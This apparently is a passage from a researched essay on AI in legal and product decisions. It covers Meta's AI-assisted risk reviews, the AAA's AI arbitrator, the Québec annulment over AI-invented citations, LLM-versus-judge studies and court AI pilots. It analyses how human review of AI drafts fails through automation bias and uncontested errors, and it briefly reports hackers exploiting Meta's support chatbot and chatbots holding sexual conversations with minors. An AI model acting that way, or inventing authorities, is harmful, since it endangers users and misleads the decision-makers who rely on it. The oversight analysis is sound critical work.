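That sounds more cautious than auditing low-risk decisions afterwards, but Protti does not say whether an expert checks every review or whether the check comes before launch. The timing matters because Meta can fix a feature after a later audit but cannot recover private data that has already leaked. Protti describes the new process as faster and more accurate but gives no error rate.

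AI now also fills in some of the paperwork and scans product proposals for problems. This could help with the weakness Krieger described, because a scan may find a risk the team overlooked. It could also introduce a new weakness, because if AI drafts a project's description and a similar model assesses it, the assessment may miss whatever the draft left out.

### Errors that nobody contests

A wrongly banned user knows about the decision, has a strong reason to fight it and can often prove that Meta was mistaken. Even if the appeal fails, the complaint leaves a record that a reporter, a court or the Oversight Board can investigate. When Meta wrongly clears a feature, no user is notified, and people who are later harmed may not connect the harm to the feature or know that Meta reviewed it.

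A product team will complain when the system wrongly holds up its launch, but no team has the same incentive to report that its feature got through too easily. If Meta adjusts the system in response to complaints, the system will probably become more lenient, even if it already misses too many risks.

Outsiders usually find out about a product's faults after the damage has started. According to EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, Meta changed its chatbots' rules only after news outlets reported that the chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Protti writes that teams complete a risk review before releasing any new feature, so the chatbot presumably passed one. The attack does not prove that the review was wrong, because Meta may have known about the risk and accepted it, and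 users cannot find out whether it did.

Because nobody appeals a wrong clearance, Meta has to look for such errors among the features it has approved. That takes a lot of checking when errors are rare. Suppose the system clears 18,000 projects in a year and 36 of those decisions are wrong. An auditor who examined 500 at random would find one error on average, and none about 37% of the time. Concentrating on riskier projects would improve the odds, provided the questionnaires described them accurately.

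Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019 provides some outside scrutiny by requiring independent audits every other year until 2039. However, a faulty feature could stay in use for up to two years between audits, and because the settlement concerns privacy, it offers much less protection against features that harm children in other ways.

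## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides agree to have a neutral person, the arbitrator, decide their dispute privately instead of going to court. Courts normally enforce the decision even if the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong, and overturn it only for narrow reasons such as bias or an unfair procedure.

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, starting with two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it, whereas people banned from Facebook have no say in who or what decides their appeal. The English judge Geoffrey Vos sets the same condition of agreement for letting a machine decide a legal dispute. An AI system summarises each side's case, analyses it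 and drafts the award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, edits it where necessary and signs it.

The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the system mainly as a tool for analysis and summaries. But under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the system "make a preliminary decision". The rules' description is more accurate because a draft award names a winner and a sum.

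### How the association built it

The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. It runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a summary of a feature in The Verge. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples and arbitrators' comments. Pipkin, one of a group of construction lawyers who tested the system during 2025, recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that the group tested each step and the developers revised the system each week in response.

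The association has not published which awards it used, which side won them, or how often the system's drafts agree with what human arbitrators decided. This matters because a system trained on past awards learns the habits of the arbitrators who wrote them. If those arbitrators tended to favour general contractors over subcontractors, the drafts may do the same. Gorer (2026) raises this risk in *AI Arbitration*. The association says in a 2026 post on the AI Arbitrator's guardrails that it evaluates the system for reliability and bias, but it gives no results.

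### Cost, speed and use

Each claim or counterclaim costs $2,500, which covers the association's administration and the human arbitrator's pay. The rules set no upper limit on the value of a claim, although in February 2026 Akin Gump described the service as open only to low-value cases.

The association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% faster. It gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. It has not published how many cases the figures are based on or explained what it compared.

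The claims about speed are also hard to reconcile. Akin Gump reports a projection of 30 to 45 days for a case that would otherwise take 60 to 75, which would be 40% to 50% faster. The current rules, which took effect two weeks after that report, give the parties up to 40 business days for their filings when there is no counterclaim. There is then a further stage for their comments, after which the arbitrator has five business days to issue the award. A case that used all the available time would take more than nine weeks, so the projection is realistic only if the parties file early.

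Few parties had tried the service by spring 2026. It had one case in February, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, and had produced no award by March. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes this partly to the need for both sides to opt in. The association received 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025. It planned to extend the AI arbitrator to other kinds of dispute during 2026, but its product page still describes only two-party construction cases decided on documents. The association has not published how many cases the system has handled, how many awards arbitrators have signed or how often they have changed the system's drafts.

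### An unpaid invoice, from filing to award

Suppose an electrical subcontractor bills a general contractor $30,000, of which $21,000 is for work in the original contract and $9,000 is for extra sockets. The contractor refuses to pay. Its site manager approved the sockets by email on 14 May, and the subcontractor installed them on 20 May, but the contract requires a signed order for extra work and nobody signed one. The contractor also wants to deduct $4,000 for faulty wiring, which the subcontractor accepts is fair.

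Suppose also that the contractor had repeatedly paid for earlier extras approved by email, so under the applicable law it can no longer insist on a signature. The correct award is then $26,000. The facts and the mistakes below are invented, but the steps come from the association's rules and product page.

1. The subcontractor files a short description of the dispute, the amount claimed and a copy of the contract, and pays the fee. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.
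2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence. The AI system and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions, so a document from the first filing counts only if a party includes it again. The subcontractor has to notice if the contract, the email or the payment records are missing. The arbitrator cannot weigh a document that neither side submitted.
3. The system summarises the case and produces a timeline, and both sides can correct them. Suppose the timeline dates the email 24 May, so that the approval seems to come after the work. The subcontractor has to spot one wrong digit and see why it matters. The contractor could spot it too, but the mistake helps the contractor.
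4. The system summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them, and then analyses each one. Suppose the analysis treats the missing signature as decisive and ignores the earlier payments. The arbitrator has to know that those payments change the legal position, and has to have read the records that show them. The parties cannot help, because they never see this analysis.
5. The system drafts the award. It rejects the $9,000 for the sockets and mistakenly deducts the $4,000 for wiring twice, which leaves $13,000. The arbitrator has to redo the calculation and check the reasoning against the documents.
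6. The arbitrator signs, and the parties see the award for the first time. They have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The subcontractor has to notice the double deduction in that time.

The subcontractor can recover the second $4,000 at the last step, which raises the award to $17,000. It cannot recover the $9,000, because the rules do not let the arbitrator reconsider the decision itself. Only the arbitrator had a chance to catch the $9,000 mistake, the most expensive in the example, during the five business days before the award was due.

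The parties can limit this risk by agreeing at the start that the award will be advisory. The subcontractor would then keep the right to pursue the claim elsewhere, but the contractor could ignore the award.

### A decision for firms that would otherwise get none

For many small firms, the realistic alternative to an AI-drafted award is writing off the debt. The lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler write in Law360 (2025) that low-value construction claims often involve so many documents that arbitrating them costs too much. Bridget McCormack, then the association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, told The Verge that most small and medium-sized businesses cannot afford lawyers. A fee of $2,500 is about 8% of the invoice in the example, which may be low enough to make the claim worth pursuing, particularly if the subcontractor can manage without a lawyer.

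McCormack also values the step in which each side checks the system's summary of its case. She cites research showing that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they feel heard and understand the reasons. A busy judge may never check with the parties that he or she has understood their case. In a documents-only case, though, nobody hears the parties speak. The association could survey both winners and losers to find out whether an AI summary makes them feel heard.

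The benefit to small firms also depends on whether their opponents agree to use the AI arbitrator. A contractor that owes money and gains from delay has little reason to agree to a faster process, which may help explain why there were so few cases in the first months.

Gorer worries about a two-tier system in which large claims get long human deliberation and small ones get an AI draft. But the AI draft is still an improvement for a firm that could never afford long human deliberation. The objection would be stronger if the association withdrew an affordable human service and left the AI arbitrator as the only cheap option. So far, either side can insist on ordinary arbitration if the contract calls for it.

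### An arbitrator who starts from a draft

Gorer's main concern is automation bias. An arbitrator normally works out the issues, weighs the evidence and writes the reasons. An arbitrator who receives all of this from the system may end up looking for grounds to approve it. In *Faster. Better. Smarter*, the association describes an arbitrator who reads the draft, reviews the evidence and then validates or adjusts the draft. According to its product page, the arbitrator gets involved earlier and edits the issues before a draft exists. Even then, the arbitrator is editing the system's account of the dispute.

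The association answers that its arbitrators are specially trained to review AI analyses, and that the drafts cite the evidence so that arbitrators can check them. Arbitrators may also rewrite any part of a draft. These protections help arbitrators catch false statements, because they can compare the draft with the cited document, but they help less with omissions. In the invoice example, no citation would lead the arbitrator to the earlier payments, because the draft never mentions them.

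In *The AI Arbitrator*, a guest essay on the association's website, a supporter of the project rejects the charge that arbitrators will simply approve the drafts, predicting that they will be especially careful because they know they are part of an important experiment. That is plausible for an arbitrator's first few dozen cases but less so for the two-hundredth, since the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* grew more lenient with practice. The association hopes to handle ten times as many cases, according to McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, so its arbitrators may eventually see many drafts.

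Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* suggests that parties will want to know how often human review confirms or overturns the system's decisions. The association should publish these figures, but a low overturn rate, such as 2%, could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators are inattentive. Having some arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing a draft would help show which.

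### The seller vouches for the service

The association sells the AI arbitrator, writes its rules and has sole authority to interpret them. It also trains the arbitrators who check the drafts, and the AI system picks one of them for each case. A party can have that person replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias, but the replacement comes from the same roster.

Much of the public evidence that the system works comes from people connected with it. Pipkin helped to test it, and the association lists him among the arbitrators for these cases. He writes on the association's website that the experience turned his scepticism into trust. His account is useful for understanding how the developers responded to criticism, but it is not an independent evaluation.

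The association points to its AI Governance Committee, which oversees ethics, compliance and the system's outputs, and to its record of nearly a century as a neutral body. It is a non-profit, and it has a real incentive to be careful because a scandal over careless awards would damage its much larger ordinary business. But the committee belongs to the association, and a non-profit that charges fees still benefits when more people use its service. Anthropic and OpenAI also test the AI reviewers they sell, but they have published miss rates that outsiders can criticise, while the association has published no error rate.

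### Practising before the case begins

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. One party can submit its arguments without the other party and receive a simulated decision. This could help a subcontractor decide whether a $30,000 claim is worth spending $2,500 on.

It could be even more useful to a large contractor with dozens of similar disputes. If the association lets users run the same facts repeatedly, the contractor could try several ways of describing a missing signature, learn which one produces the best result, and use that wording in every later case. The subcontractor may arbitrate once in ten years, so it would have little chance to learn this.

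In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association says that the arbitrator resolves a dispute, while the simulator supports one party's "strategic evaluation" of it. This distinction does not answer the concern, because a party can use what it learns from the simulator in a real case. A better answer is that a human arbitrator might see past clever wording and that companies already study the habits of human arbitrators, although no human arbitrator gives one side a private trial decision before the case begins. The association could settle much of the question by testing whether rewording the same facts changes the system's draft, but it has published no such test.

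### Who answers for the award

The association says the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting the system's mistakes, and that "the decision—and accountability—stays human". However, the rules provide little accountability, because neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case, and the parties agree not to call either to testify. Akin Gump notes that the association's ordinary rules also exclude arbitrators' liability.

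Bates and Torres-Fowler expect some losing parties to argue in court that the human arbitrator did not exercise independent judgment. The parties agreed to a preliminary decision by AI, which weakens any complaint about the use of AI as such, but they also agreed that a person would review that decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* was prompted by a Canadian award that a court set aside for overreliance on AI. It asks how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign such as an invented source.

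The best evidence would be a comparison of the system's draft with the signed award, and a record of what the arbitrator opened and changed. The losing party sees only the signed award, which needs to give no more than brief reasons. The party can ask the association for copies of other case documents at its own expense, but the association decides which are confidential.

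## A Québec award annulled because AI supplied its reasoning

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitral award that rested on legal authorities an AI tool had made up (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). The parties had chosen a human arbitrator, whereas those who use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator agree in advance that software will draft their award. A commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

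### A claim dismissed as too late

Centre de Santé Osman provides housing and care for adults under contracts with a Montréal health authority, now part of the public agency Santé Québec. Osman claimed about C$1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and again on 3 November.

A national agreement negotiated between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents providers like Osman, set out how to handle such disputes. The provider or ARIHQ had to send written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. If the dispute continued, the two sides jointly chose an arbitrator from a list of ten to decide it. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, nearly three years after the last refusal.

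The authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as late. ARIHQ and Osman replied that the 90-day limit was invalid because Québec law gives a party three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids contracts from changing that period. Jeanniot held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025. In his view, both sides had freely negotiated the clause, which set a condition for bringing a claim and did not shorten the legal period for suing.

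### Five authorities that did not exist

Jeanniot supported this conclusion with an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to cases on unrelated subjects. SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. A real decision had a similar number, but it concerned a 30-day limit set by statute, while Jeanniot had cited the nonexistent award for a 30-day limit set by contract.

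The award mentioned other cases, but only in the passages that summarised each side's arguments. Jeanniot's own reasoning had no genuine authority behind it.

Santé Québec argued that without an expert witness the court should not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI, or even that the authorities were false. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court only has to find that something is more likely than not, and anyone could look up the reference numbers.

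### The argument that failed

A Québec court can annul an award only for reasons on a short statutory list, which does not include mistakes about the law. ARIHQ and Osman relied on two of the listed reasons.

They argued first that the award violated public policy by enforcing a time limit shorter than three years. Sheehan rejected this because a court may not re-examine the merits of a dispute the parties sent to arbitration, even if Jeanniot had misread the law. However poor the reasoning, a court may annul an award on public-policy grounds only if the result conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not, because Québec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause requiring a building contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

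### The argument that succeeded

ARIHQ and Osman also argued that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure, because he had delegated part of his decision-making power to an AI tool. Santé Québec replied that the use of AI is not on the statutory list. Sheehan accepted that, but failure to follow the arbitration procedure is on the list, and he held that the procedure includes who makes the decision.

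Sheehan reasoned that parties pick an arbitrator for that person's expertise and experience, so they can expect that person to decide. They can also expect the arbitrator to write the reasons, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. He concluded from these duties, and from the need for public confidence in arbitration, that the chosen arbitrator must not delegate the drafting of the award to a third party. Clerks, researchers and translators may help, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting.

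Sheehan also listed risks of AI, such as bias and leaks of confidential information, but the rule does not depend on them. It would apply even to a tool that never invented a case, because the tool is not the person the parties chose.

A breach of procedure leads to annulment only if it is significant, so Sheehan also had to consider its effect on the award. The false authorities were central to Jeanniot's reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made him reconsider. Sheehan found that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly. He annulled the award without deciding whether Osman should be paid, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

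The finding about the outcome is the most debatable part of the judgment. A proper search might have led Jeanniot to the Court of Appeal's decision on the 120-day clause, which supports his conclusion. But another arbitrator had reportedly reached a different conclusion on the same issue, so the result was not certain. In England, the losing side would have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently, and Mayer Brown notes that a challenge could fail if the false citations made no difference.

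Jeanniot's award would probably have stood if he had cited real cases and misunderstood every one of them, because the parties had agreed to accept the risk that their arbitrator would get the law wrong. They had not agreed to the risk that something else would do his job.

### What the court left open

Sheehan wrote that an award need not be annulled merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI to help draft it. He added that the outcome might differ if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. He did not define minimal use. Correcting grammar surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether an arbitrator may rely on an AI summary of the evidence.

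The number of false citations may also matter. Gowling WLG, another law firm, stresses that every authority in Jeanniot's analysis was invented or irrelevant, which persuaded the court that he had gone beyond using AI as an aid. One false citation among twenty genuine ones would be much weaker evidence of delegation.

Sheehan also left open what should happen on appeal or judicial review, where a court can examine the decision itself and might uphold it as correct or reasonable despite the breach.

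### A similar complaint in California

John LaPaglia, a customer of the computer game platform Steam, brought an arbitration claim against its owner, Valve. He said Valve's anticompetitive conduct had made him overpay by about $3,267. The arbitrator heard the claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced his role to AI.

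LaPaglia's evidence for the last point was thin. In his petition, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes at length, he cited statements in the award that nobody had put in evidence, such as one about horror content on the children's gaming platform Roblox. The arbitrator had also allegedly told the parties that he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because of a planned trip to the Galápagos, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025). He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT who wrote the Roblox paragraph and got the answer that its style suggested AI.

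A person in a hurry can also add an unsupported fact from memory or a web search, and a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence. Valve pointed out that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding the question. The request to annul the award raised no issue of federal law, so LaPaglia had to show that more than $75,000 was at stake, but the award he was challenging was for zero dollars. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award.

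It is uncertain whether a US court would follow Québec. Federal law allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, which was LaPaglia's argument, but courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubted that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough. A party with evidence as strong as ARIHQ's could make the more serious claim that the false citations prove the arbitrator did not decide the case.

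### When the winner has to collect abroad

ARIHQ was a dispute within Québec, but the winner of an international arbitration often has to collect money in another country. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, requires its member states to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a few exceptions. A losing party that discovers AI wrote the award could rely on two of these exceptions.

The first, Article V(1)(d), applies when the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Québec provision closely mirrors this exception, so the judgment may guide courts elsewhere. Most of those courts require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the outcome.

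The other is the public-policy exception in Article V(2)(b), which allows a court to refuse to enforce an award if doing so would violate the public policy of the court's own country. The court can raise this exception even if neither party does, and it might apply even if the parties consented to the use of AI. Courts in a country that treats human decision-making as a fundamental principle could therefore refuse to enforce an AI-written award that was valid where it was made. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, though a court would still have to decide whether that rule is fundamental enough to block a foreign award.

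The exception is usually narrow. An order to pay an ordinary debt is not objectionable in itself, so the losing party would have to show that the way the award was made violated a fundamental principle. Mayer Brown suggests that French courts might draw on cases in which a party deceived the arbitrators with forged documents, but those cases are a poor comparison when the arbitrator introduced the false material himself. Sheehan's judgment is of little help here because the public-policy argument he rejected was about the time limit, not the use of AI.

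### Delegation that leaves no false citations

If Jeanniot's AI tool had found real cases, ARIHQ would have had no evidence of delegation. False citations may also suggest delegation where there was none. In a Global Arbitration Review interview that Mayer Brown quotes, Jeanniot said he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted he had not checked the authorities.

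This account does not appear in the judgment, and outsiders cannot verify it. If it is true, Jeanniot made the decision himself and was careless about supporting it. Sheehan inferred from the false citations that Jeanniot had delegated to AI, but the citations are consistent with both versions of events.

| | Genuine citations | False citations |
|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator decided | A proper award | A court may infer delegation and annul |
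| The AI tool decided | A breach that nobody can see | A court may infer delegation and annul |

Lawyers have tended to read the ruling as aimed at careless use of AI. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) stresses the lack of supervision, and Wolters Kluwer argues that drafting with AI would not have justified annulment if the arbitrator had verified the authorities. But Sheehan's reasoning also applies to an arbitrator who checks every citation in an AI draft, because that arbitrator has still not written the reasons and so may never discover that the conclusion was wrong. The rule forbids delegation, but as long as false citations are the main evidence of it, courts will mostly catch arbitrators who delegate carelessly, and perhaps some who did not delegate.

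### What could reveal it

One remedy is to make arbitrators disclose their use of AI. The American Arbitration Association already tells them to in its guidance. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), they must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. An arbitrator who had AI write the reasons from the parties' own documents would break the ban, but apparently wouldn't have to disclose the use of AI and would have little reason to admit it.

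Saved drafts would be better evidence. A dated draft containing Jeanniot's full reasoning, but none of the false authorities, would have strongly supported his account. But such drafts are hard for a party to obtain because deliberations are secret, which is one of Sheehan's reasons for forbidding delegation. A judge could inspect the drafts privately, but a dishonest arbitrator could retype an AI draft to make it look original.

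Logs kept by the AI provider would be harder to fake and could show what the arbitrator asked for, what the tool produced and when. The parties could agree at the start that the arbitrator will use only a tool that keeps such logs, and that the logs will stay sealed unless a court asks for them. The provider would have to keep the logs for at least three months after the parties receive the award, which is how long Québec gives them to challenge it. An arbitrator could still evade the arrangement by using a private account.

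Records can also protect an arbitrator who used AI properly, which is one reason Mayer Brown advises keeping them. Santé Québec cited immigration cases in which Canada's Federal Court had rejected complaints about an official's use of software. Sheehan found that those complaints failed because the evidence showed the official, not the software, had made the decision. A log could give an arbitrator similar evidence. It would be less useful if the AI tool wrote the first draft and the arbitrator changed little, because it would show how long the arbitrator had the draft before signing but not how carefully the arbitrator considered it.

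## Courts, AI judges and the claim to a human judge

The parties to the Québec arbitration had chosen their arbitrator, and the court held that he could not hand the job to anyone else. In court, by contrast, the state provides the judge, many defendants are there unwillingly, and the decision can take away someone's money, home or freedom. Researchers have tested how AI models would decide court cases, and some courts are trying out AI tools that help judges prepare or draft their work. Senior judges are debating whether people have a right to a human judge, and how much that right would matter if the human mostly approved a machine's drafts.

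### A car crash that 61 judges decided

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car crash while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect the full sum, but Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

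Klerman and Spamann wrote eight versions of the case by varying three things:

- The case is in a Wyoming or a South Dakota court. Wyoming has a fixed rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and uses its law. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
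- The accident happens in Kansas while both people live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured woman or the driver is the more sympathetic character. One might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, for example.

Each judge had 50 minutes to read one version, along with both sides' arguments and the legal sources they cited. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents, 25 times for each version, and asked it for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

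| Decisions that followed the law | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's fixed rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota's looser standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| All cases | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The judges' 52% depends heavily on the South Dakota version, which 48 of the 61 received. Under the fixed rule, where the right answer is hardest to dispute, the comparison includes only 13 judges, 3 of whom did not follow the rule.

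### Did the machine judge better?

Posner and Saran call a departure from the expected answer an "error" to match the original experiment, but they doubt the word always fits. In their view, the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh other facts, including where the crash happened. A judge who weighed those facts and chose the other state's law may have been using discretion the law allows.

Posner and Saran also suggest that some judges were trying to do justice. The judges applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, although the expected answer was to apply it in 46%. Limits like this one are unpopular with judges, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down. If judges sometimes bend a rule to avoid an unfair result, a model that never does so could make the law worse. They leave open whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

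The judges' written reasons suggest that many of the departures were mistakes. In South Dakota, 26 judges departed from the expected answer, and 14 of them reasoned that the two people lived in different states. This was true only because the driver had moved after the crash, and the law considers where people lived when it happened. Some of these judges may have settled on a fair result first and found a reason afterwards, but a simpler explanation is that they misread the test in a hurry. In real cases, judges have clerks, colleagues and more than 50 minutes. The clearest signs of a deliberate choice come from Wyoming, where two judges invoked a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas limit.

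The perfect score also needs to be read with care because, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, running one model 200 times is more like asking one person the same question 200 times than polling 200 judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the shared home state, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. If all of Wyoming's courts had used GPT-4.1, they would all have made the same mistake.

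The experiment followed an earlier one on a harder kind of case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in another experiment. How sympathetic the defendant seemed affected the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, which followed precedent, as law students' decisions had. No change to GPT-4o's instructions made it decide as the judges had. Posner and Saran concluded that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Norton and Rapoport (2025), a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this passage approvingly. In a 2026 lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

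That conclusion is easier to accept when a judge departs from a harsh rule than when a judge favours a likeable defendant. Someone who makes a poor impression deserves the same law as everyone else. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o, unlike the human judges, applied the same law whether or not the defendant was likeable.

### Law or justice, as instructed

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, give reason to doubt that telling a model to follow the law but avoid injustice would get it to do both. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Each experiment used short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness.

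People balanced law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but made little difference to the models. Models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would decide, but they were still far more rigid than people.

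If a tenant files an appeal one day late because she was in hospital, a human judge can weigh her reason against the deadline, and can treat a tenant who is a year late differently. If an AI judge behaves like the models Katz and Zamir tested, whoever writes its instructions largely decides both cases in advance. Those models are no longer the newest, but GPT-5 was even more rigid than the older GPT-4o in the car crash case.

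Katz and Zamir also found that the models varied much less than people from one answer to the next. Different models can still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than deciding cases, but the gap suggests that a court choosing a supplier would also be choosing a view of the law. Human judges hold different views too, but voters and politicians have some influence over who becomes a judge. Posner and Saran doubt that people would accept a machine over which they had no such influence.

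### Los Angeles: a drafting tool on trial

No court in these experiments used a model to decide a case. In practice, courts have started with tools that assist judges. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* describes one of them, Learned Hand, which uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing it in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries and help in drafting tentative rulings, which a judge may change after hearing the parties. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven attorneys access, and they use the tool mostly for research memos.

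Neither court would tell CalMatters whether litigants know about tests on their cases. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft apparently doesn't have to disclose it. The statewide rule leaves a similar gap. According to the ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says*, it requires courts' policies to cover any AI use by court staff, but use by judges only for tasks outside their role of deciding cases.

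The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, and that regular use is months or years away. In June its supervising civil judge, Lawrence Riff, said fears that judges are using AI to draft orders were misplaced, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). In September Riff (2026) wrote in *Los Angeles Superior Court* that humans will always make the decisions. These assurances are compatible with the drafting that CalMatters describes if no draft has been used in a live case. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and litigants have no way to check whether theirs is one of them.

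Starting with decided motions is sensible because the court can compare each draft with the real ruling, and a bad draft harms nobody. But this comparison measures only agreement with the judge, and the court has not said what result would be good enough. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported.

The contract also covers motions about which evidence prosecutors may use and requests from prisoners to reopen their cases. At a lunch for judges, two colleagues suggested that the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on claims that racial bias tainted a conviction. One judge there feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The company and the court's chief executive deny any plan to use it this way, though the court confirmed that the contract permits it.

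### Québec: assistance without drafting

The Superior Court of Québec, which annulled the arbitral award with invented authorities, ran a more cautious trial. Some of its judges were already using public chatbots on their own, and the court wanted to control this. For 98 days, ending in March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised tools for tasks such as revising text, translating, finding provisions in a code and correcting citations. The tools could not draft judgments or interpret the law, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* also rules out any help with a judge's decision-making.

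Of the nineteen judges who answered the final survey, 84% considered AI compatible with a judge's work, 89% wanted to keep the tools and 63% recommended giving them to more judges. None said that AI had influenced a decision. More than half of the 893 sessions were with the writing assistant.

The survey is good evidence that judges find such tools useful, but weaker evidence that the tools did not influence their decisions. People do not always notice what has influenced them, and a judge has an obvious reason not to report it. The Superior Court of Québec explains in its full report that it had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work. The restrictions on what the tools could do are more reassuring than the survey answers.

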